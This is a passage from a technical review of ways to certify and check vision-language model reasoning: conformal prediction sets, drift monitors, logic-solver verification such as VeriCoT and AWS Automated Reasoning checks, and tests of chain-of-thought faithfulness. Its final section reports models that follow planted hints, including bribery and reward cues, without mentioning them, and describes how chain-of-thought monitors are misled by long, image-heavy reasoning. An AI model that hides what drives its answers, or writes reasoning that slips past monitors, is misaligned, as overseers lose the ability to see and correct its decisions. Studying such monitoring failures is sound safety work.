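Even joint coverage of every reading would not guarantee a correct answer. If the program reads the number of tablets in the pack instead of the dose, each node can do its own task correctly and the answer will still be wrong. The node that produces the final answer has its own prediction set, but its threshold appears to come from a pool of all reasoning nodes. The guarantee would then hold only on average across reasoning nodes, and final answers may be harder than average. That could explain part of the gap between 90.9% and 88.6%, which Fayyazi and Akrami attribute to composition.

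An operator who needs a guarantee for the answer can run the whole system on calibration questions and calibrate on the final answers alone. The ablation with a prediction set for only the final answer is a version of this method. Used alone, the method gives no early warning of a doubtful reading, but an operator can combine it with prediction sets for the individual steps.

*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) also gives a joint guarantee for all the steps, but without the Bonferroni correction. It takes the worst score among the steps of each calibration case and applies the usual threshold rule to these worst scores. If the worst score of a new case is below the threshold, so are its other scores, and every step's set contains the true value. The method needs every step's score at once, and the scores must be on comparable scales, or one step will supply most of the worst scores.

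The theorem behind PASC is standard, but Kotte's experiments on a three-step text pipeline do little to confirm it. Kotte computes scores from the models' predicted labels rather than the true ones, so the reported "coverage" measures how often the models were confident enough. This coverage was 96.4% for targets of both 90% and 95%, and only 76.6% for a target of 80%.

Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, certify the beginning of a chain of thought. A separate model rates each step's risk of error, and the method keeps all the steps before the first one whose rating exceeds a threshold. From n calibration chains with marked errors, it chooses the highest threshold for which

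(1 + number of chains with an error in the kept part) / (n + 1) ≤ δ

With 19 chains and δ = 0.1, at most one may have an error in the part kept. In one of the paper's examples, a boy has 90 cards, loses 8 and buys 14. The chain gives the new total as 104 when it should be 96. That step's risk rating is 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156, so the method keeps only the two steps before it. The later steps follow correctly from the wrong total, so their ratings are all below 0.05, and judging each step separately would have kept them.

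At δ = 0.05, the method kept 97% of all steps in a set of arithmetic problems and 82% in a set of school maths problems. These tests used text only. Cheung and colleagues state that the certificate covers errors as annotators marked them, but not truth, the final answer or faithfulness.

### Which design choices break exchangeability

The rank argument holds only if calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable both in their images and in how the system processes them. Several features of Proof-of-Perception conflict with this requirement, and some raise coverage while others lower it.

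The most direct conflict is in the training of the certificate heads, the small networks that compute the nonconformity scores. Fayyazi and Akrami keep a calibration set apart from the main training data, but according to the paper's equations, they train the heads on the same calibration cases that set the threshold. Training lowers the scores of true values more in those cases than in new ones, so the threshold comes out too low and coverage falls. In the Proof-of-Perception experiments, the calibration nodes came from held-out data, so the heads may not have trained on them in practice. Cheung and colleagues avoid the problem by using 60% of their data to train the rating model, 20% to calibrate and 20% to test.

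Every two training epochs, a frozen copy of the model also generates altered inputs, with different fonts, added clutter or shuffled panels. The cases the system fails on go into the calibration pool, which is then no longer a random sample of ordinary inputs. This probably makes coverage of ordinary inputs higher than intended. Suppose the pool contains 1,000 ordinary cases and the threshold is the 901st smallest score. Adding 50 hard cases that score higher than all the others moves the threshold to the 946th smallest score and raises coverage of ordinary inputs from 90% to about 94.5%. The guarantee still holds for ordinary inputs, but the prediction sets are larger than necessary.

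Retries can raise or lower coverage. Suppose the set from a first reading misses the true dose on 10% of labels, and the set from a high-resolution retry would miss it on a different 10%. A controller that sees the first set before deciding whether to retry could, in the worst case, accept the first set whenever it is wrong and retry whenever the second set would be wrong. The final set would then miss the dose on 20% of labels, although each reading on its own meets the 90% target. With better choices, the final set would nearly always contain the true dose. An operator cannot tell from the guarantee for a single reading which of these will happen.

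One remedy is to fix the controller and its working thresholds first, run the whole system on fresh calibration cases, and calibrate a last threshold on the final outputs. The calibration then accounts for the choices to accept or retry. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, address a related problem in text systems that can answer at once or search for more information. They divide the tolerated error among the rounds so that one guarantee holds whether the system stops early or continues.

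Proof-of-Perception also has a problem with its choice of unit. It calibrates on nodes, but nodes from the same document are not independent because they share its blur, layout and fonts. Ten thousand nodes from 200 documents contain far less information than ten thousand nodes from separate documents. A node's input also depends on earlier sets and the controller's decisions, so changing a threshold changes the inputs of later nodes. Cheung and colleagues avoid both problems by treating each question and its finished chain as one case. The steps within a chain can then depend on one another in any way, as long as the chains are exchangeable.

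#### Wrong labels and shortened sets

Pseudo-labels can also undermine the guarantee, even when exchangeability holds. Some calibration nodes have no known true value, so Fayyazi and Akrami use pseudo-labels, which come from another model or from working backwards from the correct answer. If the system labels new cases in the same way, the cases remain exchangeable, but the guarantee covers the pseudo-label instead of the true value. If 4% of pseudo-labels are wrong, a 90% guarantee for pseudo-labels ensures only 86% for true values. Fayyazi and Akrami do not report what share of their labels were pseudo-labels or how many of those were wrong.

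In practice, wrong labels often do less harm than this. *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Einbinder, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calibrated an image classifier on labels from a single annotator, who disagreed with the majority of about 50 annotators on roughly 5% of images. Coverage of the majority label was 93% with these labels and 90% with clean ones, because the errors raised the threshold. But coverage fell below the target in a simulation where the errors mislabeled rare classes as the most common one.

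Pseudo-labels are likely to contain the harmful kind of error. If the labelling model and the text recogniser both read a smudged 5 as a 6, the wrong label gets a low score, and the threshold drops when it should rise. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) presents a correction for a known rate of labelling errors, but it assumes that, given the true label, the errors do not depend on the image, which is false when a smudge causes the error.

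The other feature limits each set to five candidates for a text string and three for a box. If the true dose is the sixth most plausible candidate, the system discards it even when its score is below the threshold. The VLM also generates only a limited number of candidates, which may not include the true one. An operator can account for both problems by giving a calibration case an infinite score whenever the true value is missing from the shortened list. If that happens in more than 10% of cases, no threshold can achieve 90% coverage. Zhou and colleagues instead allow the set to include "Can't Answer", and their guarantee requires the set to include it when none of the sampled answers is correct.

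Measured coverage was close to 90% for every type of node, so these effects were probably small on the benchmarks or cancelled out. This test result is useful evidence about similar documents, but the conformal theorem does not extend it to other documents. If the test nodes also had pseudo-labels, the measured coverage partly reflects how well two models agree.

### One patient, one document

Even when every assumption holds, 90% coverage is only an average, so the set for any one patient may miss the true dose. A small set is no safer than a large one. If the reader assigns 99% probability to 8 mg on a label that says 5 mg, the set is {8 mg}, which looks as certain as a correct reading.

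The misses can also be concentrated in a single document. Suppose one document in ten is so faded that all its readings are wrong, while every reading in the other nine is right. If all the documents have the same number of nodes, node coverage is exactly 90%, but the certificates for the faded document are useless.

Separate thresholds for known groups help to some extent. A pharmacy could calibrate handwritten and printed labels separately and get 90% coverage for each if it has enough examples of both. Cheung and colleagues suggest this for groups that an operator can define in advance and recognise in use. It can't guarantee coverage for a single patient, because nobody has a calibration set for one patient's label.

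Another approach gives more weight to calibration images that resemble the new one. Fuchs, Bary and Macq (2026) tested it on natural photographs in *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models*. Weighting by the cosine similarity of the image features was no better than ordinary calibration. Applying a non-linear transformation to the similarities made the prediction sets significantly smaller on average, and the guarantee still held, though only as an average over all images.

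### When new inputs drift away from the calibration data

A deployed label reader will eventually encounter new printers, packaging and cameras. Fayyazi and Akrami tested altered versions of TextVQA and found that coverage for text strings stayed between 89.8% and 90.3%. F1 fell from 72.9 to between 69.6 and 71.4, and the controller used more of its budget. But the alterations were changed fonts, clutter, slight geometric distortion and shuffled panels, and the calibration pool already included hard cases of the same kinds. Without those cases, the drop in coverage was about 2.5 points larger. The test therefore shows that the system can be prepared for changes its designers foresee, but it provides little evidence about unforeseen ones.

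Unforeseen changes can reduce coverage to zero. Li calibrated classifiers on one collection of network traffic and applied them to another. In all 12 combinations tested, the sets missed the true class every time, even where the model's first guess was right in 78% of cases. This can happen because a model that is very confident on its calibration data gets a strict threshold. If the threshold is 99%, the method excludes a correct guess to which the model assigns a probability of 90%. Between 96% and 100% of Li's sets were empty. Operators can detect empty sets without knowing the true answers, which makes them an easy warning sign to monitor. But drift that makes the model confidently wrong would not produce empty sets.

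*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) provides a running test for drift. For each new case with a known answer, the basic version computes a p-value, which is roughly the share of scores at least as high as the new case's score. As long as the cases are exchangeable, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The monitor keeps a running total that starts at 1, and a simple version multiplies it by 1.5 − p after each case. This factor averages 1 when nothing has changed, so the total has no tendency to grow. Unusually high scores give small p-values, which make the total rise. For example, thirteen p-values of 0.05 in a row take it from 1 to above 100.

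If the alarm goes off at 100, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. This is a much stronger guarantee than a 1% false-positive rate per case.

To avoid raising an alarm for every harmless change, *WATCH* also reweights the calibration cases to match the new mix of inputs. If a pharmacy starts to receive more handwritten labels, the handwritten calibration cases get more weight. The alarm is meant for changes that reweighting cannot correct for, such as a kind of label absent from the calibration set or a change in the relation between images and correct answers.

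The test needs true answers for cases from the service, so someone has to keep reading a sample of labels by hand. It also treats incoming cases as a stream of separate predictions, but in a system that chooses its own next step, part of the drift comes from the system's own actions. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists guarantees for such systems as an open problem, and notes that researchers have not yet studied whether conformal methods for time series, which cope with changing data, would work for them.

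## Checking written reasoning with a logic solver

Calibration can limit how often a model misreads a label, but it does not show that the rest of the reasoning follows from that reading. A logic solver, a program that proves whether one formula follows from others, can check this. Solvers cannot process English, so a language model first has to translate the chain of thought into formulas. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to every step of a chain. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a related service called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written rules. The published tests of both systems use only text.

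### Follows, contradicts or stays open

For the medicine label, let d be the printed dose and a the answer, both in milligrams. The sound chain then becomes:

- "The label reads 5 mg": d = 5
- The user's request for double the dose: a = 2d
- "Twice 5 is 10": a = 10

To test the last line, the solver searches for values that make the first two formulas true and the last one false:

d = 5, a = 2d, a ≠ 10

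There are none, so the answer follows. The invalid chain doubled 5 and got 25. No values satisfy d = 5, a = 2d and a = 25 together, so the solver reports a contradiction.

The solver can neither prove nor refute some other steps. Suppose the chain also includes the step that 10 mg is within the daily limit. With L for the limit, the formula is a ≤ L, which is true if L is 20 and false if L is 8, and the chain doesn't specify L.

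VeriCoT fills such gaps by looking for missing premises. It handles each step as follows:

1. A language model translates the step into SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers. If the existing variables cannot express the step, the model adds new ones and tries again, up to three times.
2. Z3, a widely used solver, tests whether the formula follows from what the chain has already established or contradicts it.
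3. If the step is open, the model proposes premises from the question, a source document or common sense. VeriCoT discards any that contradict earlier statements and runs the solver again.
4. Optionally, a language model judges whether the source supports each premise, or whether a common-sense premise is acceptable.

VeriCoT passes a chain only if every step follows. It labels each failed step as contradictory, ungrounded (no suitable premise supports it) or untranslatable. In a tax question, for example, it could not translate "there might be jurisdictional implications" because the remark expresses a possibility rather than a definite claim.

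VeriCoT's labels depend on which premises the model writes down. Feng and colleagues work through a chain about Charlie, who was born in 2005. Given the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. They say that VeriCoT would report "at most 15" as a contradiction, but their formulas don't rule it out, since an age of 10 satisfies both limits. A contradiction would require another premise that sets a minimum age. In one of their logic puzzles, a chain wrongly claims that the only case of one animal eating another is the mouse eating the tiger. The rabbit also eats the dog in the puzzle, but this fact was not among the translated premises, so VeriCoT called the step ungrounded and missed the contradiction.

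### What VeriCoT's tests found

Feng and colleagues ran VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 400 puzzles made up of short facts and rules from ProofWriter, 340 biomedical questions from BioASQ, and 367 questions about US tax law from SARA. The fourth column of the table can be calculated from the others.

| Dataset | Chains that passed | Right answers among passed chains | Right answers among failed chains | Right answers overall |
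|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 60.8% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80.5% | 81.4% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 78.8% | 80.0% |

Passing is a strong sign of a right answer on ProofWriter, whose sentences are easy to turn into logic. On the biomedical questions, the difference is only four points, which could easily be chance with about 86 passing chains. The eight-point difference on tax law is also uncertain because it is based on about 56 passing chains.

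These figures also measure whether answers are right, but VeriCoT is meant to find bad reasoning, which can accompany a right answer. Measuring how many flawed chains it lets through would require people to mark the errors in the chains by hand, as annotators did for the text data that Cheung and colleagues used.

VeriCoT passed far more chains than the other methods. Explanation-Refiner, an earlier method that uses a theorem prover to repair explanations, passed 14.8% on ProofWriter and 1.5% on BioASQ. A version of VeriCoT that did not look for missing premises passed only 3.3% and 2.9%, because most chains leave out facts that readers take for granted. On tax law, Explanation-Refiner and a simpler direct translation passed only about 25 and 18 chains, but a higher share of those chains (92.0% and 94.1%) had right answers than of the chains VeriCoT passed.

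Searching for premises is risky because the language model itself proposes the statements that allow a step to pass. It could supply "the daily limit is 20 mg" as common sense, and the open step about the limit would then follow. Language-model judges approved 87% to 96% of the premises that VeriCoT took from the context and 84% to 93% of its common-sense premises. But a proof depends on all its premises, so the chance that at least one is wrong grows with the length of the chain.

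Feng and colleagues also let the model revise failed chains using the solver's feedback. The pass rate rose from 45% to 60% on ProofWriter, from 25% to 33% on BioASQ and from 15% to 25% on SARA, while the share of right answers changed by less than two points. Training a smaller model to prefer chains that passed raised its pass rate by about four points and its accuracy by less than one, if at all. In the tax example, the model passed on its second attempt by deleting the remark about jurisdiction, which made the argument tidier but meant it was no longer a record of how the model first reached its answer.

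### What Amazon's 99% measures

Automated Reasoning checks start from a document such as an airline's refund policy. A language model turns the document into variables and mostly if-then rules, which the company's staff can review and correct. When a chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises and claims. By default, the service accepts a translation only if all three agree, and it uses a solver to compare their formulas. With M for the rules, P for the premises and C for a claim, the main results are:

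- **Valid:** M and P together imply C.
- **Invalid:** M and P together imply that C is false.
- **Satisfiable:** M and P leave C open.
- **Impossible:** P contradicts M.

Other results cover text that is ambiguous, untranslatable or too complex. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes the service and gives an example where the solver is clearly useful. A visitor over 65 has $35.40 to spend on a low-season park ticket, and a chatbot says this is not enough. The park's rules involve discounts, a processing fee, tax and credits sold below face value. The solver found that a visitor who buys $15 of credit for $9 can get in for $35.34, so it reported the chatbot's claim as Satisfiable. Two Claude models judged the same answer and accepted it.

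When the service became generally available in August 2025, AWS advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy". It repeated the 99% figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). The closest published measurement is in the paper by An and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at AWS. They adapted a public set of questions about policy documents to make 563 examples, a third of which the service should not approve, and ran each one three times. The main measure is what they call soundness:

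soundness = 1 − wrong approvals / all decisions = 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%

In logic, a sound method never proves a false conclusion from true premises. An and colleagues use "soundness" to mean the share of decisions that are not wrong approvals. A service that approved nothing would score 100%, and they acknowledge that the measure is incomplete without recall, the share of right answers that the service approves.

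| Method | Right answers approved, of 1,131 | Wrong answers approved, of 558 | Soundness | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 5.6% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 7.8% |
| Three language-model judges agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 7.6% |
| One language-model judge | 400 | 35 | 97.9% | 8.0% |
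| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | 976 | 118 | 93.0% | 10.8% |

The service's accuracy, in the ordinary sense of the share of decisions that were correct, was only 42.4%, because it failed to approve 85% of the right answers. About one in 18 of its approvals was wrong. This error rate depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, and would fall to about one in 76 if a chatbot were right 90% of the time instead of 67%.

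With a single translation, the service's approvals were about as reliable as those of a single language-model judge, so adding a solver did not by itself make approvals more trustworthy on this test. Most of the improvement came from requiring translations to agree, which helped more than requiring judges to agree. Even this comparison is uncertain, because there were only ten wrong approvals and some may have come from repeated runs of the same example.

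An and colleagues made most of the wrong answers mechanically, for example by removing a condition or reversing a claim, and they note that real chatbot errors may look different. Their test set is not public, and there seems to be no public independent test of the service. They did not correct the translated rules by hand for the main test. In a smaller study of Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of human correction raised recall from 25% to 45.5% and reduced wrong approvals from two to zero. That study had only 18 wrong answers, so the true rate of wrong approvals could still be up to 15%.

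A chatbot can also use the solver's feedback to rewrite a rejected answer. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of Valid answers from 9% to 46%. The service itself judged those answers, and each new attempt gives a wrong answer another chance to pass, so the 99.4% measured on single answers does not apply to rewritten ones. A small check against human labels was encouraging. Of 14 questions that the source documents could not answer, the service approved an answer to one after up to ten rounds, whereas the three language-model judges approved answers to nine.

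### Errors that a solver cannot find

AWS's documentation page *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* is more careful than the advertising. It explains that the translation may contain errors and that only the solver's step is mathematically sound. A Valid result therefore proves that the formal claim follows from the formal rules and premises, but not that those formulas match the English text.

*FOL-Proof* (2026) reports that only 23.1% of 3,000 translations into logic by language models were correct on one of its benchmarks. Asking another model to check them helped little, because two such judges accepted about 95% and 90% of the incorrect translations, along with nearly all the correct ones. *FOL-Proof* instead checks translations with fixed rules of meaning, which agreed with the reference verdict in 99.7% of cases. Such rules suit benchmarks with regular sentences but may not work on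 ordinary writing, which is more varied.

Comparing several translations catches an error only if the models don't all make it. If a label says "5 mg twice daily" and all three models translate the daily dose as 5 mg instead of 10 mg, the confidence score is still a perfect 1.0.

A translation can also leave something out. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the rules have no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service might approve this. The service can list the words it could not translate, but it does not block answers, so the operator has to read that list.

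Even a perfect translation does not make a statement true. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a false mathematical bound that a model translated faithfully into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Of the study's checks, only a numerical test found the error. The study also checks for contradictory assumptions, because a solver can prove anything from them.

A solver also cannot test faithfulness, because a chain that omits the model's use of the pharmacist's note translates into the same formulas as the sound run. When Amazon (2024) announced the service, it promised to show customers "exactly why a model arrived at an outcome". The service can show which rules support the answer, but not whether the model relied on them.

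### When the premise comes from an image

Suppose a pharmacy requires a pharmacist's approval for any dose above 12 mg. The label says 8 mg, but the VLM reads it as 5 mg and tells the user that the doubled dose needs no approval. The solver receives:

d = 5, a = 2d, approval is necessary exactly when a > 12

The solver correctly proves from these formulas that no approval is needed. But the proof is useless because d = 5 is false. The true doubled dose is 16 mg, so approval is needed.

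When the source is text, a judge can at least compare a premise with it. VeriCoT and Amazon's service can't check a premise against an image, so an operator would have to give them the VLM's description of the image. According to AWS's documentation, premises may come from the chatbot's answer as well as from the question, so the service could take "The label reads 5 mg" as an assumption and never test it.

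Several methods do compare a chain's statements with the image. *CoRGI* (Yi and Shang, 2025) splits a VLM's explanation into separate statements, looks for visual evidence for each one, and removes or corrects unsupported ones before the final answer. *Grounding the Score* (2026) lists the visual facts that each step relies on and compares them with a structured description extracted from the image. It uses the resulting reliability score to adjust the steps' ratings. Either method could catch the misreading in the pharmacy example, unless the method itself misread the label in the same way.

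*VERDICT* (2026) comes closest to checking both the visual premises and the logic. One prompted model scores how well the image supports a step, and another scores whether the step follows from the question and earlier steps, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The second model's instructions call it a "Formal Logic Auditor", but its score is a model's judgment rather than a solver's proof. None of these three methods establishes that the visual premise is true, so a solver would still have to assume it.

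An operator could combine a solver with the candidate sets that conformal prediction produces. If the set for the label is {5 mg, 8 mg}, the premise becomes "d = 5 or d = 8". The solver can still prove that the doubled dose is at most 16 mg, but it cannot determine whether approval is necessary, so the service would send the case to a pharmacist. If the sets contain the true dose for 90% of labels, and the rules and translation are correct, at most 10% of labels can lead to a false conclusion. Neither VeriCoT nor Amazon's service currently works this way.

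### Where a narrow guarantee is enough

An and colleagues answer the criticism of low recall by arguing that, in a bank or an insurance company, wrongly telling a customer that they qualify for an interest-free loan is much worse than asking staff to check a correct answer. Human review of the rules is expensive, but a company can reuse the corrected rules for every later question. Peter van der Putten, who heads an AI laboratory at the software company Pegasystems, told ITPro (*AWS wants to drastically cut down AI hallucinations*) that the checks could be useful in narrow domains with known rules, but are not a general solution to false statements.

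This defence is reasonable when the facts come from a reliable source, such as an employee's start date in a personnel database, and the rules are clear. Even so, at the rates in the main test, a service that checks 1,000 answers would approve only 106, six of them wrong, and return the other 894 for revision or human review. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

A newer AWS product avoids part of the translation problem. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes Greenlight, a service in preview since December 2026 that checks the actions of AI agents. Agents act through tool calls, which are already structured data, such as a refund command with an amount, so the solver can work with the amount directly. Greenlight blocks calls that break a rule. A language model still drafts the rules from company documents, and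 the company's staff approve them.

AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said at the launch that the logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation", according to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*. His colleague Shawn Bice was more cautious, telling Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* that a proof holds only for the rules and the system that a customer has specified and modelled. For instance, if a rule limits an order to 12 mg, an agent that misreads an 8 mg label could still order 5 mg without breaking the rule.

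## Whether the written reasoning shows what the model took from the image

A chain of thought can cite the medicine label even when the model took its answer from the pharmacist's note. Researchers test for this by changing the image, the accompanying text or the chain itself and checking whether the answer changes. These experiments use images, unlike the published tests of logic solvers. In most of them, the written reasoning was a poor guide to what the model took from the image.

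### When the model settles on an answer

In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open VLMs with 2 to 38 billion parameters. Twelve were instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained to follow instructions but not specifically to reason at length. The other six were reasoning-trained, so they write long chains of thought before answering. The models answered multiple-choice questions with pictures, covering geometry (MathVerse), physics (PhyX) and school science (ScienceQA).

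In the main runs, the models wrote at most five steps. After each step, the researchers added the word "Answer:" and read off the probability that the model gave each option. A model that gives the right option 70% before the first step and 95% after the last already favoured it before writing anything. The researchers also cut each chain of steps short at every possible length, made the model answer from what was left, and counted the right answers at each length.

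A third measure, net gain, compares the answer a model gives without any reasoning with the one it gives after the full chain:

net gain = (wrong first answers corrected / all wrong first answers) − (right first answers overturned / all right first answers)

Suppose a model first answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. If reasoning corrects 20 of the 40 wrong answers and overturns 6 of the 60 right ones, the net gain is 20/40 − 6/60 = 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Accuracy rises from 60% to 74%.

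The main finding is that models commit to an answer early and then reinforce it. On questions a model answered correctly, the probability of the correct option rose over the reasoning steps. On the others it fell, while the probability of the wrong option the model finally chose stayed high or grew. Sorting questions by outcome guarantees that the two groups end apart, so the evidence for early commitment is that they separated within the first few steps. Shortening the chains gave similar evidence for the instruction-tuned models, whose accuracy on the geometry problems hardly depended on how much of the chain they kept. The reasoning-trained models improved steadily with each additional step. On ScienceQA, further steps added little for most models of either type.

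In one geometry problem, for example, two lines cross, angle 1 is 50°, and the diagram shows angle 2 opposite it, so angle 2 is also 50°. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking chose 50° when it had to answer without reasoning. Its first reasoning step only restated that two lines cross at a point, but after that step its preferred answer was 130°. In the remaining steps, it justified 130° by stating that the angles lie side by side on a straight line. Such angles do add up to 180°, but the angles in the diagram are opposite each other, and the model never went back to check.

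The effect is weaker in reasoning-trained models than the phrase "early commitment" suggests. When Sánchez Villegas and colleagues removed the five-step limit, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B had typically settled on its right answers before writing a single step (the median was 0). The median for the reasoning-trained version was step 6 for right answers but step 1 for wrong ones. Its counts for the geometry problems, from which one can calculate net gain, also show reasoning doing real work:

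| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | Where the problem appears | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers overturned | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | Full text plus diagram | 96 of 164 | 30 of 272 | 0.48 |
| Instruction-tuned | Entirely in the image | 146 of 283 | 47 of 153 | 0.21 |
| Reasoning-trained | Full text plus diagram | 185 of 309 | 5 of 127 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning-trained | Entirely in the image | 162 of 328 | 16 of 108 | 0.35 |

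The reasoning-trained version has the higher net gain in both formats, but it started from first answers that were little better than guesses. Guessing among four options would get about 109 of the 436 problems right, and the model's first answers got 127 right in one format and 108 in the other. When the problem came with full text, it still finished behind the instruction-tuned version, with 307 right answers against 338.

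Reasoning helped both versions less when the whole problem was in the image. The paper says that instruction-tuned models gain most in that format. That may be true of others in the set, but the counts for this one show the opposite. When it had only the image, its reasoning changed almost a third of its correct first answers to wrong ones.

A model that computes an answer before it writes any reasoning may still describe the calculation accurately. For example, it may double 5 in one pass and then write out the step correctly. But the written reasoning did not produce the answer, so errors in the reasoning may not affect it. In another of the paper's examples, InternVL3-38B calculated an angle of 130°, which was not among the options, and then chose the correct answer, 100°.

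### A misleading hint beside the picture

The second experiment tests whether a reader can tell from the written reasoning what led the model to its answer. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues took the geometry problems presented entirely in the image and added a text hint pointing to a wrong option. In one version, a Stanford professor had supposedly indicated the answer. In others, the user suggested it, the model had supposedly bribed a member of staff for the solution, or a line of debugging output showed which option would earn a reward. Because the text contained nothing else about the problem, any shift towards the hinted option had to come from the hint.

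They sampled ten responses to each problem with the hint and ten without, and calculated the total effect:

total effect = P(hinted option, with hint) − P(hinted option, without hint)

If a model picks the hinted option in 20 of 100 responses without the hint and 60 of 100 with it, the total effect is 0.4. At least 40 of those 60 answers are due to the hint, although nobody can tell which 40. A monitor that attributes only 30 of the 60 to the hint has missed at least 10.

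Every kind of hint except the debugging line consistently shifted the answers, and hints from the professor had more influence than hints from the user. As text, the debugging line had an effect in fewer than 10% of cases for most models, but it worked when the researchers drew it into the image. The other hints worked about equally well in either place. A model that reads labels could therefore be influenced by stray words on the packaging as well as by an accompanying note.

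Two monitors, both Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct but with different instructions, then read the chains. The hint monitor received the hint and had to decide whether it had influenced the answer. The image monitor was not told about any hint and had to decide whether the reasoning was based on the image. The score multiplies sensitivity (the share of influenced answers that a monitor catches) by specificity (the share of uninfluenced answers that it clears), so a perfect monitor scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.25.

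The paper presents the scores as charts, and they run in opposite directions for the two types of model:

| Models that wrote the chains | Hint monitor | Image monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned (Qwen2.5-VL, 7B and 32B) | Lower score, because the chains seldom mention the hint | Higher score, because short chains expose contradictions |
| Reasoning-trained (Qwen3-VL-Thinking, 8B and 32B) | Higher score, because the chains often mention the hint | Lower score, because long chains look visually based |

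A reasoning chain from Qwen2.5-VL-7B shows the first pattern. The bribery hint gave the answer as 90°. The model calculated 55°, noted that this was not an option, and chose 90° without mentioning the hint. The hint monitor therefore classified the hint as ignored. Because the calculation did not support 90°, the image monitor correctly classified the answer as not determined by the image.

Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking produced the opposite result on a problem about a tangent to a circle. It derived the correct length, 2√3, from the diagram and confirmed it by a second method. Then it wrote that the professor had given the answer as 6, and chose 6. The hint monitor caught this easily. The image monitor classified the answer as visually based because nearly everything in the long reasoning chain was about points, angles and lengths in the diagram.

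Long, fluent reasoning can mislead a monitor because its references to the image are easy to find but are weak evidence of what decided the answer. A chain of reasoning might describe twenty features of a diagram correctly, then take its conclusion from a one-sentence hint that cites a professor. The model could also work backwards from the hint without saying so, and describe the diagram to fit it.

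In the tangent example, though, what had happened was explicit in the chain. The image monitor was even instructed to reject a chain whose answer contradicts the observations in it, so the mistake was partly the monitor's. A stronger monitor might do better, although InternVL3-38B, which the researchers also tried as the monitor, did worse at judging reliance on the image. The instruction-tuned models also belong to an older Qwen generation than the reasoning-trained ones, so comparing these four models can't separate the effect of reasoning training from other differences between the generations.

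For an operator, the image monitor's weakness matters more than the hint monitor's success. A pharmacy can search for mentions of a pharmacist's note only if it knows that notes are a risk. To catch influences nobody has thought of, it would need a general check of whether the reasoning relies on the image, and that check is least dependable on the longest chains of reasoning.

### Changing the visual steps

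Some VLMs can request a crop of the image while they reason, and the software adds the enlarged crop to the context before the reasoning continues. The crop looks like stronger evidence than a sentence about the image because anyone can inspect it. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested whether the crops affect the answers of two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner.

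They altered either the text or the images in a finished chain and kept the other fixed. GPT-4o inserted small mistakes into the written steps. They replaced each image crop with one from the wrong place, which overlapped the original by less than about 10%. The test sets, V\* Bench and HR-Bench, ask about small details in high-resolution images, where zooming in should matter most. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The last row is for a model that Liu and colleagues trained to choose better crops.

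| Model | V\* Bench: text altered | V\* Bench: crops replaced | HR-Bench 4K: text altered | HR-Bench 4K: crops replaced | HR-Bench 8K: text altered | HR-Bench 8K: crops replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −13.1 | −1.1 | −13.3 | −0.8 | −9.0 | +0.1 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −8.2 | −1.6 | −4.5 | −0.1 | −3.2 | −0.6 |
| Trained for better crops | −17.8 | −3.7 | −17.8 | −0.6 | −16.9 | −1.7 |

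For DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, every effect of altering the text is statistically significant, and none of the effects of replacing the crops are. The answers barely depend on the crops, even though the crops look like evidence.

The models may still be using the image despite this result. The full picture remains in the context, so a model may have read the detail from there. The written steps also stay fixed, and a step written after the original crop may already state what the crop showed. If the chain says "The zoomed-in label reads 5 mg", replacing the crop with a patch of blank cardboard leaves the 5 mg in the text. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because it stays the same if five answers change from right to wrong and five change from wrong to right.

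*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) changes the original image instead. An image-editing model removes one object, such as a backpack, from a photograph, and a VLM answers the same question about both versions, explaining each answer. If the answer probabilities shift a lot, the object mattered, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The test score is the correlation between the size of the shift and whether either explanation mentions the object. A score of 0 means that how much an object affects the answer is unrelated to whether it is mentioned.

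Automatic filters rejected most of the edits, leaving 5,307 image pairs from two datasets, A-OKVQA and SNLI-VE. Across eight open VLMs, the average correlation for chains written before the answer was 0.20 on A-OKVQA and 0.13 on SNLI-VE. The chains mentioned influential objects only slightly more often than irrelevant ones.

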